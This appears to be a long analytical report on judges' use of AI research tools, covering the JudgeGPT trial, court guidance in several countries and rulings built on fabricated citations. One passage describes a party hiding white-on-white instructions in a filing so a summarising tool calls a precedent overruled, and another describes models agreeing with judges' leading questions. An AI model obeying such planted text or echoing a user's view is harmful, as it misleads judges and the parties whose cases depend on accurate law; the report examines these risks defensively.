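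Only the later volunteers were randomly assigned among the trial's three arms. Mehmood and colleagues explain in the registered plan that 979 judges signed up first, and that a draw in February 2024 decided only whether they would train then or in September. Another 580 signed up later, and a second draw split them among the three arms, in groups of 218, 180 and 182. The early volunteers rated their own legal research ability at about 6.7 out of 10, compared with 6.2 for the later ones, and reported heavier workloads. Comparing all 1,197 trained judges with the other two arms therefore mixes the effect of training with differences between early and late volunteers.

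The fully random comparison uses only the last 580 judges and gives weaker results. In the full sample, JudgeGPT with targeted training raised the share of judges who said they used generative AI at least once or twice a week by about 14 percentage points. Among the later volunteers, the increase was about 8 points, which could be due to chance. The plan also called for the 180 judges' version of JudgeGPT to display a warning about hallucinations. If it did, the two groups with access differed in more than their training.

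After 40 weeks, judges with targeted training had sent an average of more than 200 prompts each, about four times as many as judges who took the general course. But the number of active users fell from a peak of 692 in March 2025 to 234 by May 2026, about 15% of registered accounts.

In the follow-up survey, 55% of the control group said they used AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. Most of these judges were probably using general chatbots, since they had no JudgeGPT accounts. The trial therefore can't show how judges with JudgeGPT compare with judges who don't use AI.

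### Whether the tool increased the number of resolved cases

Pakistan publishes resolved cases by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts. They took the share of each district's judges who had trained in March 2024 and looked at how the number of resolved cases changed that year. Their estimate is

extra cases a year ≈ 9,239 × share of judges trained

The share was about 20% in the median district, which gives 1,848 extra cases, or 6.3% of the average district's 29,201. The 6.3% therefore depends on the 487 judges in the first stage, not on all 1,559.

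The random draw determined which volunteers trained first, but not how many judges volunteered in each district. A district with many volunteers would usually end up with a high share of trained judges. If such districts were also improving faster for other reasons, the estimated effect of JudgeGPT would include that improvement. Mehmood and colleagues found no significant link between the share trained and earlier caseloads or court size, and the estimated differences before 2024 were small. These results are reassuring, but comparing districts with similar numbers of volunteers would be more convincing. Much else changed in 2024, when courts nationwide resolved nearly 5 million cases, up from 3.3 million the year before. The tool could account for only a small part of that rise.

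The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Mehmood and colleagues calculate that each trained judge resolved 38.5 more cases a month, a gain of a third. But from March to August 2024, when almost all users were from the first stage, registered accounts averaged only about ten conversations a month. Each conversation would have had to lead to nearly four extra resolved cases. A judge might reuse one draft order several times, but probably not that often.

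The data also appear to contain an error. The paper's summary statistics list 48 as the maximum share of judges trained, but a share can't exceed 1. If impossible values entered the main calculation, a few districts could have had a large effect on the result. The estimate stayed positive when the researchers left out one region at a time, so no single region accounts for the positive result. The trial makes it plausible that JudgeGPT helped courts resolve more cases, but the 6.3% estimate is a weak basis for predicting another court's gain.

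The same applies to the estimate that each dollar spent on running JudgeGPT saves $38.50. It assumes that eight judges with the tool can replace ten without it, though no court in the trial cut a judge's post. It also leaves out the labour cost of building and maintaining the system.

### Whether the extra rulings were sound

Faster rulings are no benefit if more of them are wrong, so Mehmood and colleagues first looked at appeals. Appeals did not rise in districts where more judges were trained, and may have fallen by less than 1%. The count covers only appeals within the district courts. Reversals by the High Courts would be better evidence of legal error, but they take years and could not yet be observed.

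Appeals are also a poor measure of the errors that a precedent tool causes. There were about 19 appeals for every 1,000 resolved cases, so the parties did not challenge about 98% of the outcomes. If a judge applies *Marsh v Dole* because the tool missed *Pell*, and neither party knows about *Pell*, the losing party has no obvious reason to appeal.

The second measure was the quality of written judgments. Judges submitted about 4,000 of their opinions as part of the course. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, compared each judge's opinions from before and after the training for clarity, use of the facts and legal reasoning. It rated the later opinion higher in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for the control group. The comparison covers only 259 judges, and the difference is not statistically firm.

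Two Pakistani lawyers checked 90 of the pairs without knowing which opinion came first. Leaving out ties, they agreed with the model 70.6% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (73.0%). But opinions by judges who had JudgeGPT contained more text that a detector classified as AI-generated, and a language model may rate prose higher when a related model has polished it. The lawyers may also have preferred the polished prose, and a well-written opinion can still rely on a ruling that does not exist.

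The paper does not measure citation accuracy, so the trial gives no rate for fabricated citations, misrepresented holdings or missed controlling cases. Its count of "legal arguments" is the number of references to statutes and precedents in a judgment, so a fabricated citation counts the same as a real one. The system that classified the judges' conversations received their prompts but not JudgeGPT's answers, so it could not detect errors either.

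Mehmood and colleagues have the opinions from before and after training, so an independent team could still look up every citation in a random sample from each arm. Independence matters because the researchers built the tool they were evaluating. They registered the trial in advance and declare no financial conflict of interest, which limits the risk of bias, but they still chose how to measure success. Their registered primary outcomes do not include the court records behind the 6.3% figure because, they explain, those records only became available later.

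The survey gives another reason to check. Judges with JudgeGPT did not report spending significantly more or less time on legal research. If they resolved a third more cases in the same hours, each case received about a quarter less research and writing time. The trial can't show whether the tool removed wasted effort or judges did less checking.

### What judges asked for

JudgeGPT's records show more directly how judges used it. Judges sought information about the law in nearly 60% of prompts. In about a fifth, they had already settled the substance and wanted the tool to produce or edit the text. In another fifth, they delegated substantive work, such as choosing the outcome, working out the reasons or writing an opinion with little guidance.

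One judge described a dispute between two brothers over a business and asked "what should be the fate of case?" Another asked whether an accused person was entitled to bail in a smuggling case. Users had 135,021 conversations with JudgeGPT between March 2024 and May 2026. If they delegated substantive work at a similar rate throughout, they did so in roughly 25,000 of those conversations.

Judges used the tool for precedent less than its design might suggest. On average, a judge asked for specific authorities in 12% of conversations and asked about a pasted document, including requests for summaries, in 4%. The largest category, at 40%, was general legal questions with no request for a citation, such as whether a plaintiff must appear in person when filing a family suit. The course warned judges that hallucination is especially likely with such open questions. An answer may also depend on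 a precedent that the judge never asked to see.

Targeted training reduced the share of open questions and increased the shares of text improvement and summarising. Mehmood and colleagues see this as a move towards safer use, and per prompt it probably was. But judges with targeted training sent about four times as many prompts as judges with the general course. If even 40% of their 200 prompts were open questions, those 80 would outnumber all the prompts the other group sent in the same period. Training can make the average prompt safer while giving each judge more chances to rely on a wrong answer.

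These records show what judges asked, but not how they used the answers. The question alone doesn't show whether a judge kept the decision, because a judge can ask who should win and then disagree with the reply, or ask an innocent-looking question about notice periods and copy the answer into a judgment. To measure reliance, researchers would have to compare the answers with the judgments that followed and check whether judges corrected the wrong answers.

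### How a leading question draws an agreeable answer

Judges can also influence the advice they receive by how they phrase their questions. Suppose a judge thinks that *Marsh v Dole* requires landlords to give some notice, but not in writing, and asks the tool, "*Marsh* doesn't require written notice, does it?" The tool may agree and supply reasons. If a colleague asks, "*Marsh* requires written notice, doesn't it?", the tool may agree with that too. Each judge then believes that independent research has confirmed their original view.

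This could happen for at least two reasons. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people often like answers that agree with them. The prompt's wording also affects JudgeGPT's search, so asking about one reading may bring back passages that use that reading's language.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how easily arguments sway a model. They chose 15 appeals on which the judges disagreed, five each from the US Courts of Appeals, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales and the Irish Supreme Court. They treated a dissent as a sign that competent lawyers could reach either answer. Language models of differing ability then wrote arguments for each side, and other models acted as the judge.

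The method keeps the case the same and changes the advocate. If a model finds for the landlord when a strong advocate argues the landlord's side, but for the tenant when a weak advocate argues that same side, the quality of the advocacy has changed the result. Suttle and Lillis also swapped the order of the arguments and ran a version in which the model received arguments from only one side. They report significant differences between the results with one advocate and with two.

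A leading question resembles the one-sided version, since the model receives only the case for the judge's first impression. But the study tested advocates' arguments, whereas a leading question may contain no argument, only a hint about the answer the judge wants. The study therefore doesn't show how often a judge's wording would change a precedent tool's answer. *TriBench-Ko* used leading prompts, which are closer to that situation, but it tested models on set tasks, not in conversation with judges.

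Openness to persuasion is not itself a defect, since, as Suttle and Lillis point out, a judge who never responds to a good argument is as bad as one who agrees with whoever spoke last. They also cite earlier research in which models gave way more easily on subjective questions than on factual ones. If the same is true in law, a tool will probably be fairly steady on whether *Pell* overruled *Marsh* but less steady on how broadly to read a holding, which is the kind of question where a judge most needs an independent view.

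The practical remedy is to ask a neutral question, such as "What did *Marsh v Dole* decide about the form of notice, and what other readings are possible?" A judge who has already asked a leading question can open a new conversation and ask the opposite one. If the tool agrees both times, its agreement is not evidence for either reading. A judge who pastes in both parties' briefs can similarly reverse their order and check whether the answer changes.

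### What might keep the judge's view independent

Researchers have tested some countermeasures more directly than others, and much of the evidence comes from people who are not judges.

| Countermeasure | Closest test | What that test did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Noting a provisional view first | Simulated criminal cases with AI advice | Judges, precedent and real cases |
| Reading the ruling before the summary | The same experiment, indirectly | Rulings and summaries |
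| Asking for the strongest contrary authority | Car experts who had to argue against a suggested price | Legal research and AI advice |
| Targeted training | The JudgeGPT trial | Whether judges accepted fewer wrong answers |

Having judges note a provisional view before they see the tool's output has the best support. In the experiment by Agudo and colleagues, wrong advice misled people less when they had already given their own judgment. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found something similar outside law in *To Trust or to Think*, where 199 people were asked to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI system. Designs that made people think before accepting the advice, such as having them decide first, reduced overreliance more than explanations did. People liked those designs least, which suggests that busy judges would skip the step if it were optional.

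A provisional view can become an anchor too. A judge who writes "the baker should win" may read every later ruling with that result in mind. For legal research, it may be safer to write down what the answer depends on. In the baker's case, that would be the form of the notice, its length, whether telling the manager was enough, and whether any later ruling had changed the law. The judge can then look for an authority on each point. This is one of the few precautions that could expose an omission, because the judge would notice if the tool's answer didn't address one of the four points. Writing the list takes a minute or two and doesn't require the judge to guess the result.

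Reading the ruling before the summary should work for the same reason as deciding before seeing advice. A judge who reads the summary first may see in the ruling only what the summary led them to expect. If the judge instead reads the holding in *Marsh* first and puts it into one sentence, they can compare that sentence with the tool's. Few judges have time to do this for every citation, so they should reserve it for the ruling that decides the case. Reading in this order doesn't help if the tool has missed that ruling.

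Asking for the strongest contrary authority makes the tool search again and gives the judge something to weigh. The idea has a basis in psychology. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer asked car experts to value a used car after suggesting either a high or a low price. The suggestion had much less influence on experts who first had to give reasons why it might be wrong. But those experts thought of the reasons themselves. A judge who asks a tool for them may just rely on its second answer instead of its first.

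The judge should ask for the strongest binding authority against the provisional answer and tell the tool to report if it finds none, because a model told to find a contrary ruling may invent one or stretch a real one. In the baker's case, a good answer would be *Pell*, but the judge still needs a citator in case the tool's collection lacks it.

The largest trial included JudgeGPT's course, which taught judges to verify answers. Trained judges used the tool more and in somewhat different ways, but no other effect of the training is known. A judicial academy could cheaply test whether trained judges catch more of the tool's mistakes. It could give judges closed cases with AI answers, some containing a planted error and some leaving out the controlling ruling, and count how many of each they noticed. In the same session, it could randomly assign some judges to write down the issues first and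 others to ask for contrary authority, to test whether those habits help. The test should also include correct answers, since a judge who learns to distrust everything gains little from the tool.

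## Following court guidance on permitted use, disclosure and records

Whether a judge may use AI to find precedent depends on the jurisdiction. Guidance in England and Wales advises against it, a national resolution in Brazil allows it with conditions, and the Indian state of Kerala limits its trial judges to approved tools. All three leave the judge responsible for the result. They differ much more on whether the parties should know about the judge's use of AI and what records a court should keep.

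### Who is covered and how binding the rules are

US federal judges and their staff received interim guidance on 31 July 2025. In a letter to the Senate that October, the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) described it as general suggestions to use while the judiciary works on a more permanent policy. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* quotes the committee's chairman calling for firmer and permanent rules. FedScoop's *Use of Perplexity, ChatGPT behind error-ridden orders, federal judges say* reports that at least one judge wrote a chambers policy to apply until national rules arrive.

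State courts make their own rules. California lets each court adopt or ban generative AI, as Clough (2025) reports in *California Courts Set AI Rules Allowing Flexibility For Judges*. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that the courts' policies must address hallucinated output. New York's interim policy covers all judges and staff, even when they work on personal devices, according to the CADE Project's *New York courts adopt interim policy on AI use*.

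The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) applies to judges in England and Wales, their clerks and other support staff. It dates from 8 October 2025 and replaced an April version. Brazil's rules have more force. The Conselho Nacional de Justiça, which oversees the country's courts, issued *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) and gave courts a year to bring existing AI projects into line. An amendment, *Resolução nº 674, de 25 de março de 2026* (2026), changes the article on the national oversight committee.

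In an April 2025 ruling, Pakistan's Supreme Court approved the use of AI for research and drafting. Daily Times' *SC recommends AI guidelines for judiciary in landmark verdict* (2025) reports that the court asked two national bodies to write detailed guidelines.

India has state policies and a national draft. Kerala's High Court issued a policy in July 2025 for district trial judges and the staff, clerks and interns who assist them. Jhalnia (2025), in *Bench and Bot*, criticises it for leaving out appellate courts. The Indian insolvency case supports this criticism, because an appellate tribunal repeated all six false authorities. Gujarat's policy of April 2026 does cover its High Court and bans the use of AI in judicial reasoning and in preparing judgments, according to Gujarat Samachar's *Gujarat High Court releases strict policy on use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

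The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) would apply to every court and tribunal in the country. The court published the draft for comment on 3 June, and the Hindi news site Jagran (2026) still called it a draft in late November. Each High Court's chief justice would decide when the regulations take effect in the courts under it. Singla (2026), in *Governing AI In Indian Courts*, expects friction because India's 25 High Courts run their own administration.

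### Whether judges may use AI for research

| Rules | Is research allowed? | Which tools? | Who checks the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal interim guidance | Yes, with extreme caution on novel questions | Each court is encouraged to consider defining tasks for locally approved tools | The user, independently |
| England and Wales | Not recommended for finding new information | Any secure tool, preferably on a work device | The judge, against maintained authoritative legal sources |
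| Brazil | Yes, to support a decision | Preferably the court's own, or a private subscription if it has none | The judge |
| Kerala | Yes, by implication | Only those approved by the High Court or Supreme Court | The judge |
| India, national draft | Yes, with prior written approval | Those approved by the court's AI authority | The officer responsible for using the tool |
| Pakistan Supreme Court | Yes | Left to future guidelines | The judge |

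The English guidance justifies its advice by noting that public chatbots do not answer from authoritative databases. That reason is weaker for a precedent tool that searches real rulings, but the advice covers "AI tools" in general. Judges may still use AI to remind themselves of material they would recognise as correct. This condition is sensible because a judge who knows landlord law is most likely to notice that *Pell v Strand Estates* is missing from an answer, but it offers little to a judge who is new to the subject and needs the most help.

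The English guidance lists summarising long texts as a potentially useful task, provided the judge takes care that the summary is accurate. A judge who follows the guidance would therefore find *Marsh v Dole* in a conventional database and might then ask an AI tool to summarise it.

Brazil sets a different limit. The resolution classes finding relevant "qualified" precedents, roughly those that lower courts must follow, as low risk. Deciding how a precedent applies to particular facts is high risk, and judges may not use private or outside generative AI for that. If *Marsh v Dole* were a Brazilian case, a judge could ask ChatGPT which rulings deal with notice to tenants, but not whether *Marsh* entitles the baker to damages. A court could use its own tool for the second question only after an impact assessment, and the tool would then need regular audits.

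This distinction is clear in principle but hard to maintain in a conversation with a chatbot. A model asked for rulings on lockouts will often also explain who should win. Some judges also ask for the conclusion directly, like the JudgeGPT user who asked what the "fate of case" should be.

The Indian draft is the most favourable to AI. It creates a presumption in favour of responsible adoption, so an authority that refuses a tool must record its reasons. Permitted uses include precedent retrieval, citation verification and document summarisation. Before approving a tool, the authority must assess its risks, including hallucination. It may, but need not, order a test of the tool's accuracy away from live cases.

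The draft then requires courts to carry out an in-house audit at least once a year, and they could not share a tool's source code or datasets for an audit elsewhere. This protects confidential material, but it leaves the work to courts that may have no AI specialists, which was Québec's difficulty. Nothing in the draft appears to stop a court from publishing its test questions and the tool's scores, which would let outsiders judge the result without seeing the code.

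### Which errors the checking rules catch

Most of these rules require judges to check what the tool produced. Checking makes an invented case easy to catch because the case appears in the answer. But if the tool misses a case such as *Pell*, a judge can verify every word of the answer and still not learn that the case exists.

| Checking rule | Invented case | Misstated holding | Missed controlling case |
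|---|---|---|---|
| Kerala: verify every citation or reference | Yes | Only if the judge also reads the ruling | No |
| US federal guidance: verify all AI output | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pakistan: always verify AI output | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brazil: interpret, verify and review the output | Yes | Yes | Only if a party cites the case |
| India, national draft: take reasonable care to verify accuracy | Yes, unless the officer waives the check | Yes, with the same exception | No |
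| England and Wales: check authoritative sources and avoid AI for finding new law | Yes | Yes | Partly, because the judge searches elsewhere |

The table assumes that judges follow the rules fully. In practice, a busy judge may take "verify" to mean only confirming that the case exists. A clearer rule would require the judge to open the ruling and read the paragraphs that contain the holding. Confirming that a case exists does not catch misrepresented holdings, which make up a large share of Charlotin's database. The database records false statements, so it would not include a controlling case that nobody mentioned.

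Kerala's rule covers a broad range of tools, although what it tells judges to verify is narrow. Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI* reports that the rule extends to approved databases of cases and statutes that use AI to generate or summarise results. This avoids a problem exposed by the American survey, where some judges may not have thought of a feature inside Westlaw as AI.

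The Indian draft defines the problem most clearly. It counts both fabricated and misstated precedents as hallucinations, so nobody could argue that a tool worked properly just because the case it cited was real. But the draft lets the officer using the tool skip verification after recording the reasons in writing. It doesn't limit those reasons, and an overworked judge could honestly write "lack of time". It would be safer to allow this only for a ruling that the judge has recently read in full.

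The phrase "maintained authoritative legal sources" in England's guidance is the most useful wording in any of these documents. It rules out checking an answer with a second chatbot, which might otherwise pass as independent verification. "Maintained" also suggests a source that is kept up to date, so a judge who takes the word seriously would check the ruling's later treatment as well as its text. However, the guidance does not mention citators.

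The same guidance also warns that a party can hide instructions in a filing by printing them in white on a white background, where a summarising tool can read them but a person can't. A landlord's brief could contain an invisible line telling the tool to describe *Marsh v Dole* as overruled. Checking the summary against the visible brief might reveal a problem, and looking up *Marsh* in a citator would show whether it had been overruled.

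The rules include no instruction to look for what the tool left out. A court could add a sentence requiring judges to check a ruling in a citator and run at least one search outside the tool before relying on it to decide a disputed point. The citator would catch a case like *Pell*, and the outside search might catch one like *Osei v Hart*. Limiting the duty to rulings that decide a disputed point would keep the work manageable.

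### Whether judges should tell the parties

| Rules | Must the parties be told? | What records must the court keep? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal interim guidance | Users should consider whether to disclose, and to whom | None mentioned in the official account | Users are accountable, with no penalty mentioned |
| England and Wales | Not generally | None, and judges should turn off chat history in public chatbots | The judge is personally responsible, with no penalty stated |
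| Brazil | The judge may choose | An automatic log when AI helps to draft a ruling | Monitoring without discipline, and possible referral |
| Kerala | No duty reported | Each use, the tool and how a person verified the output | Penalties |
| India, national draft | Yes, when AI materially assists | A register of tools and a database of incidents | An inquiry into prohibited uses, and possible suspension of the tool |
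| Pakistan Supreme Court | Decisions must be transparent and open to challenge | Left to future guidelines | Delegating core judicial functions is misconduct |

Parties can't contest a source if they don't know the judge used it. Suppose the judge in the baker's case tells both sides that a tool has found *Marsh v Dole*. The landlord's lawyer then has a reason to check whether *Marsh* is still good law and can point out *Pell* before the judge rules. After the ruling, correcting the mistake would take an appeal. The parties in the Indian insolvency case apparently had no such chance before the first ruling.

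The usual argument against making judges disclose their AI research is that they have never had to disclose clerks' memos or database searches. Under the English guidance, judges likewise generally don't have to describe the research behind a judgment. A judgment names the rulings it relies on, and on this view the parties can challenge those rulings however the judge found them. Disclosure could also expose a judge's provisional thinking, and judges need some privacy to consider arguments they may later reject. A question such as "is there any way to distinguish *Marsh*?" may suggest that the judge has chosen a winner, when the judge is only testing an idea.

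The comparison with clerks is only partly convincing. A judge can ask a clerk to explain a conclusion, and a clerk's mistake usually stays in one chambers. A precedent tool can give the same wrong answer to every judge who asks a similar question, and lawyers are more likely to spot the pattern if they know which tool the judges used. An ordinary database search returns rulings and leaves the judge to interpret them, while an AI summary does some of the interpretation. The argument for disclosure is therefore stronger when a tool has interpreted a ruling than when it has only found one.

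In Brazil, the judge who signs a ruling chooses whether to mention in it that AI was used. Courts have a general duty to tell outside users about AI in the services they receive, but the resolution makes an exception for the text of judicial decisions (Menna Barreto, 2026, *Magistrado é obrigado a informar o uso de IA na decisão?*).

The Indian draft goes furthest and would require courts to inform the parties "in a timely and accessible manner" when AI materially assists in a way that may affect their proceedings. This duty covers every permitted use, including precedent retrieval. The court would also declare its use of AI on a standard form, and parties and their lawyers would file a similar declaration for AI-assisted documents. In England, judges don't normally have to disclose their use of AI, and neither do lawyers, provided they use it responsibly.

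A general notice such as "the court used AI in preparing this judgment" wouldn't tell the parties' lawyers which authority to check. If most judges use some AI feature, the notice could soon appear in most rulings. It might also prompt appeals against sound rulings, or give judges a reason to hide their use of AI.

Telling the parties about the authorities would help them more. Before ruling, a judge could send both sides a list of any decisive rulings that neither had cited and allow a few days for comments. The judge would do this whether a tool, a clerk or a keyword search had found the rulings, so the list would reveal nothing about the judge's questions. In the insolvency case, this would probably have exposed the six false authorities before they did any harm. This would cause some delay, and parties without lawyers may not be able to use the list well.

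The list would not cover a case that a party had already cited but the tool misdescribed. If a tool's summary influenced how the judge read such a case, the notice should name the tool and the date its collection ends. A lawyer who learns that the collection ends in December 2024 knows to search for rulings from 2025 onwards.

The studies described so far did not test whether disclosure helps parties find errors. A court could test this by sending parties the list of authorities in a random half of its cases and counting how often a party replies with a ruling the judge had missed.

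### What records a court needs

Suppose the baker wins because the tool missed *Pell*, and the landlord appeals. To find out why the tool missed it, an investigator would need the judge's question, the passages the search returned, the tool's answer and the version of the tool in use that day. These records would show whether the search failed to find *Pell* or the model received it and left it out. A search failure needs a change to the search or the collection, while an omission by the model needs a change to the model or its instructions.

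None of the rules clearly requires a court to keep all four. English judges using a public chatbot should turn off the chat history if they can. According to the guidance, this should keep their data out of training and permanently delete the conversations after 30 days. This sensibly protects confidential information, but an appeal can take much longer than 30 days, as the Indian insolvency case did.

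Brazil requires an automatic entry in the court's internal system whenever generative AI helps to draft a ruling, for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. But the AI products that courts buy must also offer a way to delete past questions or not store them, so a court could know that AI had helped with a judgment without being able to find out what the judge had asked. Electronic case systems that use AI must at least display which models and versions they run, with a review every year or after a significant change.

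Kerala's records are more useful for checking the judge's work. Courts there must record every use of AI, including the tool and how a person verified the output. An appeal court could tell what the judge had done from an entry reading "opened *Marsh v Dole*, read paragraph 31, checked citator", but not from one reading only "verified". Keeping such notes by hand takes time, and judges may fill them in from habit.

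The Indian draft's record-keeping rules cover tools more than cases. Each court would have a register of approved tools, their audits and any incidents. Officers would have to immediately report errors that could have legal consequences, and each High Court's AI secretariat, which supports its AI committee, would share the lessons with other High Courts. This works only if somebody notices the error. If one judge discovered that a tool regularly missed recent Supreme Court rulings, judges in another state could learn of it without repeating the mistake.

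Storage is not a serious obstacle. A search that retrieves ten passages of 1,000 tokens each produces roughly 40 kilobytes of text. Even if each of the 135,021 JudgeGPT conversations had included ten such searches, the passages would take up about 54 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone.

Confidentiality is the more serious objection. Judges who expect the parties to read their questions may ask fewer or switch to a personal account that the court can't see. A court could reduce this risk by sealing the questions and answers, allowing only an appeal court or an auditor with a stated reason to read them, and deleting them once the time for appeals has passed. It could keep the list of retrieved rulings separately, since it reveals much less about the judge's thinking and is enough to show whether the search found *Pell*.

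### What happens when a judge breaks the rules

The rules are mostly clearer about what judges should do than about what happens if they don't. The English guidance sets out a procedure for reporting leaks of confidential information, but not for reporting a false authority. Pakistan's Supreme Court treats delegating core judicial functions as misconduct, which is a serious sanction for letting a machine decide a case. But it doesn't clearly cover a judge who decided the case personally and failed to check a citation. Delegation would also be hard to prove without a record of the tool's answers.

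In India, the draft would let a party apply to the court for a remedy if a prohibited use of AI had caused harm. Relying on an unchecked precedent is not on the list of prohibited uses, so the losing party in the baker's case would normally have to appeal instead. That party might still be helped by the ban on "undisclosed, opaque, or unexplainable" systems in any process that may materially affect a person's rights. If the ban covers a judge who doesn't tell the parties about a tool, secrecy alone could justify an application. Read strictly, though, the ban on opaque systems could exclude most language models, including those used for legal research that the draft allows elsewhere.

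Brazil's national committee monitors breaches. It has no disciplinary powers, but it can refer breaches to a body that does. Courts must report "adverse events" to the committee within 72 hours of identifying them. These include incidents that harm the provision of services. A ruling based on a false precedent arguably qualifies, but the resolution doesn't mention such rulings.

Under Kerala's policy, judges must promptly report errors in an approved tool's output to the principal district court, which passes them to the High Court's IT department for a safety review. The policy also carries penalties for violations, according to Telangana Today's *AI tools not for decision making* (2025). A judge who discovers a false citation in his or her own judgment may hesitate to report it, since the report could be evidence of poor checking. Judges would probably report more errors if the court protected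 prompt and honest reports from discipline, and it could still penalise judges who conceal errors.

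## Correcting a ruling and deciding who answers for it

When a judge's ruling relies on a false authority, someone has to decide whether the ruling stands, who corrects it and who is responsible. Two US federal judges faced these questions in July 2025. Each removed the faulty order from the public docket within a day of a complaint, but in one case an appeals court was still dealing with the errors 15 months later.

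### Two drafts published by mistake

On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey refused to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders of CorMedix, a drug company. On 22 July, a lawyer for CorMedix told him in a letter that the opinion contained a series of errors. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, published an excerpt. In three of the cited cases, the court had dismissed the claim, but the opinion described it as refusing to do so. Many quotations did not appear in the decisions cited for them. Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, notes that the opinion also attributed to the defendants statements they denied making. Looking up the citation numbers would not have exposed these errors, because they concerned real cases and the parties' own words.

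The lawyer also warned Neals that the errors had come up in another shareholder lawsuit in New Jersey, against Outlook Therapeutics. Litigants there had cited the CorMedix opinion barely three weeks after it was issued, and the lawyers were now filing briefs about its mistakes.

Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. In his docket entry, he explained only that the court had entered it in error, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. He filed a corrected version on 19 August, with a footnote about a preliminary draft issued "inadvertently". Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that he again refused to dismiss the lawsuit.

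On 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. An appeal court later found that his order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties, quoted four phrases that are not in the law and cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*).

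The state pointed out errors in the order on 22 July. A day later the court replaced it with a corrected version, dated 20 July like the original, and removed the original from public view. When the state asked him to restore the original, Wingate refused and called the mistakes "clerical".

Neither judge publicly mentioned AI until Grassley wrote to them in October. Neals (2025) and Wingate (2025) then explained themselves in letters to the director of the courts' Administrative Office.

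| | Neals | Wingate |
|---|---|---|
| Who used which tool | A law school intern used ChatGPT for research, against chambers policy | A law clerk used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public court documents |
| Which review the draft skipped | Several levels, including citation-checking software | Several levels, including citation-checking software |
| Who noticed | Lawyers for the company | Lawyers for the state |
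| First explanation | The court entered the opinion in error | "Clerical" mistakes |
| October explanation | Human error in publishing an early draft | "A lapse in human oversight" in publishing an early draft |
| Change in chambers | A written ban on generative AI for research and drafting, and stricter review | Review by a second clerk, with a printed copy of every cited case |

Publishing the wrong draft explains why nobody reviewed it beforehand, but not why nobody in Neals's chambers noticed the mistake for three weeks. In both cases, the losing side found the errors.

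Wingate's new procedure is better than Neals's at catching false authorities, because nobody can print a case that doesn't exist and a second clerk can check every quotation against the printed case. The intern broke a ban that Neals had already given orally, and writing it down doesn't help chambers detect a breach. Neals also distinguishes drafting with generative AI from using ordinary research products with built-in AI, so it is unclear whether a clerk may rely on a summary written by Westlaw's AI.

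Wingate's procedure came too late for his corrected order, which still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a case that doesn't exist. The news site Mississippi Today questioned the citation that month, but Wingate didn't mention it in his October letter.

The state appealed against a later order, a preliminary injunction that also blocked the law. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that one appeal judge asked whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision. On 22 October 2026 the panel vacated the injunction and sent the case to a different trial judge. It cited the errors in both versions of the first order and what it considered misreadings of Supreme Court precedent. Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, quotes the panel's description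 of the proceedings as "a botch job, to say the least".

The panel didn't decide whether the law is constitutional, but the state can now enforce it while the case continues. The teachers and students who had won the injunction lost its protection, although nothing suggests they caused the false citations. They might have lost it anyway because of the misread precedents.

### Whether the ruling should stand

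Indian courts have given two different answers on what happens to a ruling that cites a false authority. In *Gummadi Usha Rani*, a property dispute that began in Vijayawada in 2019, a court-appointed lawyer inspected the land and filed a report. The defendants asked the trial judge to strike out the report. She refused in August 2025, citing four rulings that do not exist.

On appeal, the Andhra Pradesh High Court asked the trial judge to explain. She said she had used an AI tool for the first time and had believed the rulings were genuine. In January 2026, in *Civil Revision Petition No. 2487 of 2025*, Justice Tilhari accepted her explanation and let the order stand. He held that non-existent citations do not invalidate an order if it states the law correctly and applies it correctly to the facts. He checked her reasoning against two genuine Supreme Court decisions, which treat such reports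 as evidence for a court to weigh. The defendants could still challenge the report at trial, so in his view the order did them no harm.

The defendants went to the Supreme Court of India. In February 2026, in *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao*, the court barred the trial court from acting on the report for the time being and said it would examine the consequences of using such rulings. In July the same two judges decided *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, the insolvency case with six false authorities. They declared that a ruling based on fabricated precedent is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the fabricated material affected the result. Courts must set such a ruling aside "even if an iota" of that material entered the decision.

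We can compare the two approaches in the baker's case. The landlord should win because spoken notice is valid under *Pell v Strand Estates*. *Crane v Whitby* doesn't exist, even within the example. The last row concerns a different tenant, who got no notice at all and is owed damages.

| What the trial judge does | Andhra Pradesh test | Supreme Court's "iota" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Finds for the landlord, citing *Pell* correctly and adding *Crane* | The order stands | The order falls |
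| Finds for the landlord, citing only *Crane* | The order stands, because *Pell* gives the same result | The order falls |
| Finds for the baker, citing an invented ruling that requires written notice | The order falls | The order falls |
| Finds for the baker, citing only real rulings but missing *Pell* | The order falls on appeal, as an ordinary legal error | The same |
| Sets damages partly by comparison with an invented award | Hard to say | The order falls |

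Both approaches correct a wrong order, but they differ when the result is right or when nobody can tell whether it is. An appeal court can decide for itself whether spoken notice is enough, but it can't easily work out what damages a trial judge would have awarded without the invented comparison. The Andhra Pradesh test therefore works best on pure questions of law.

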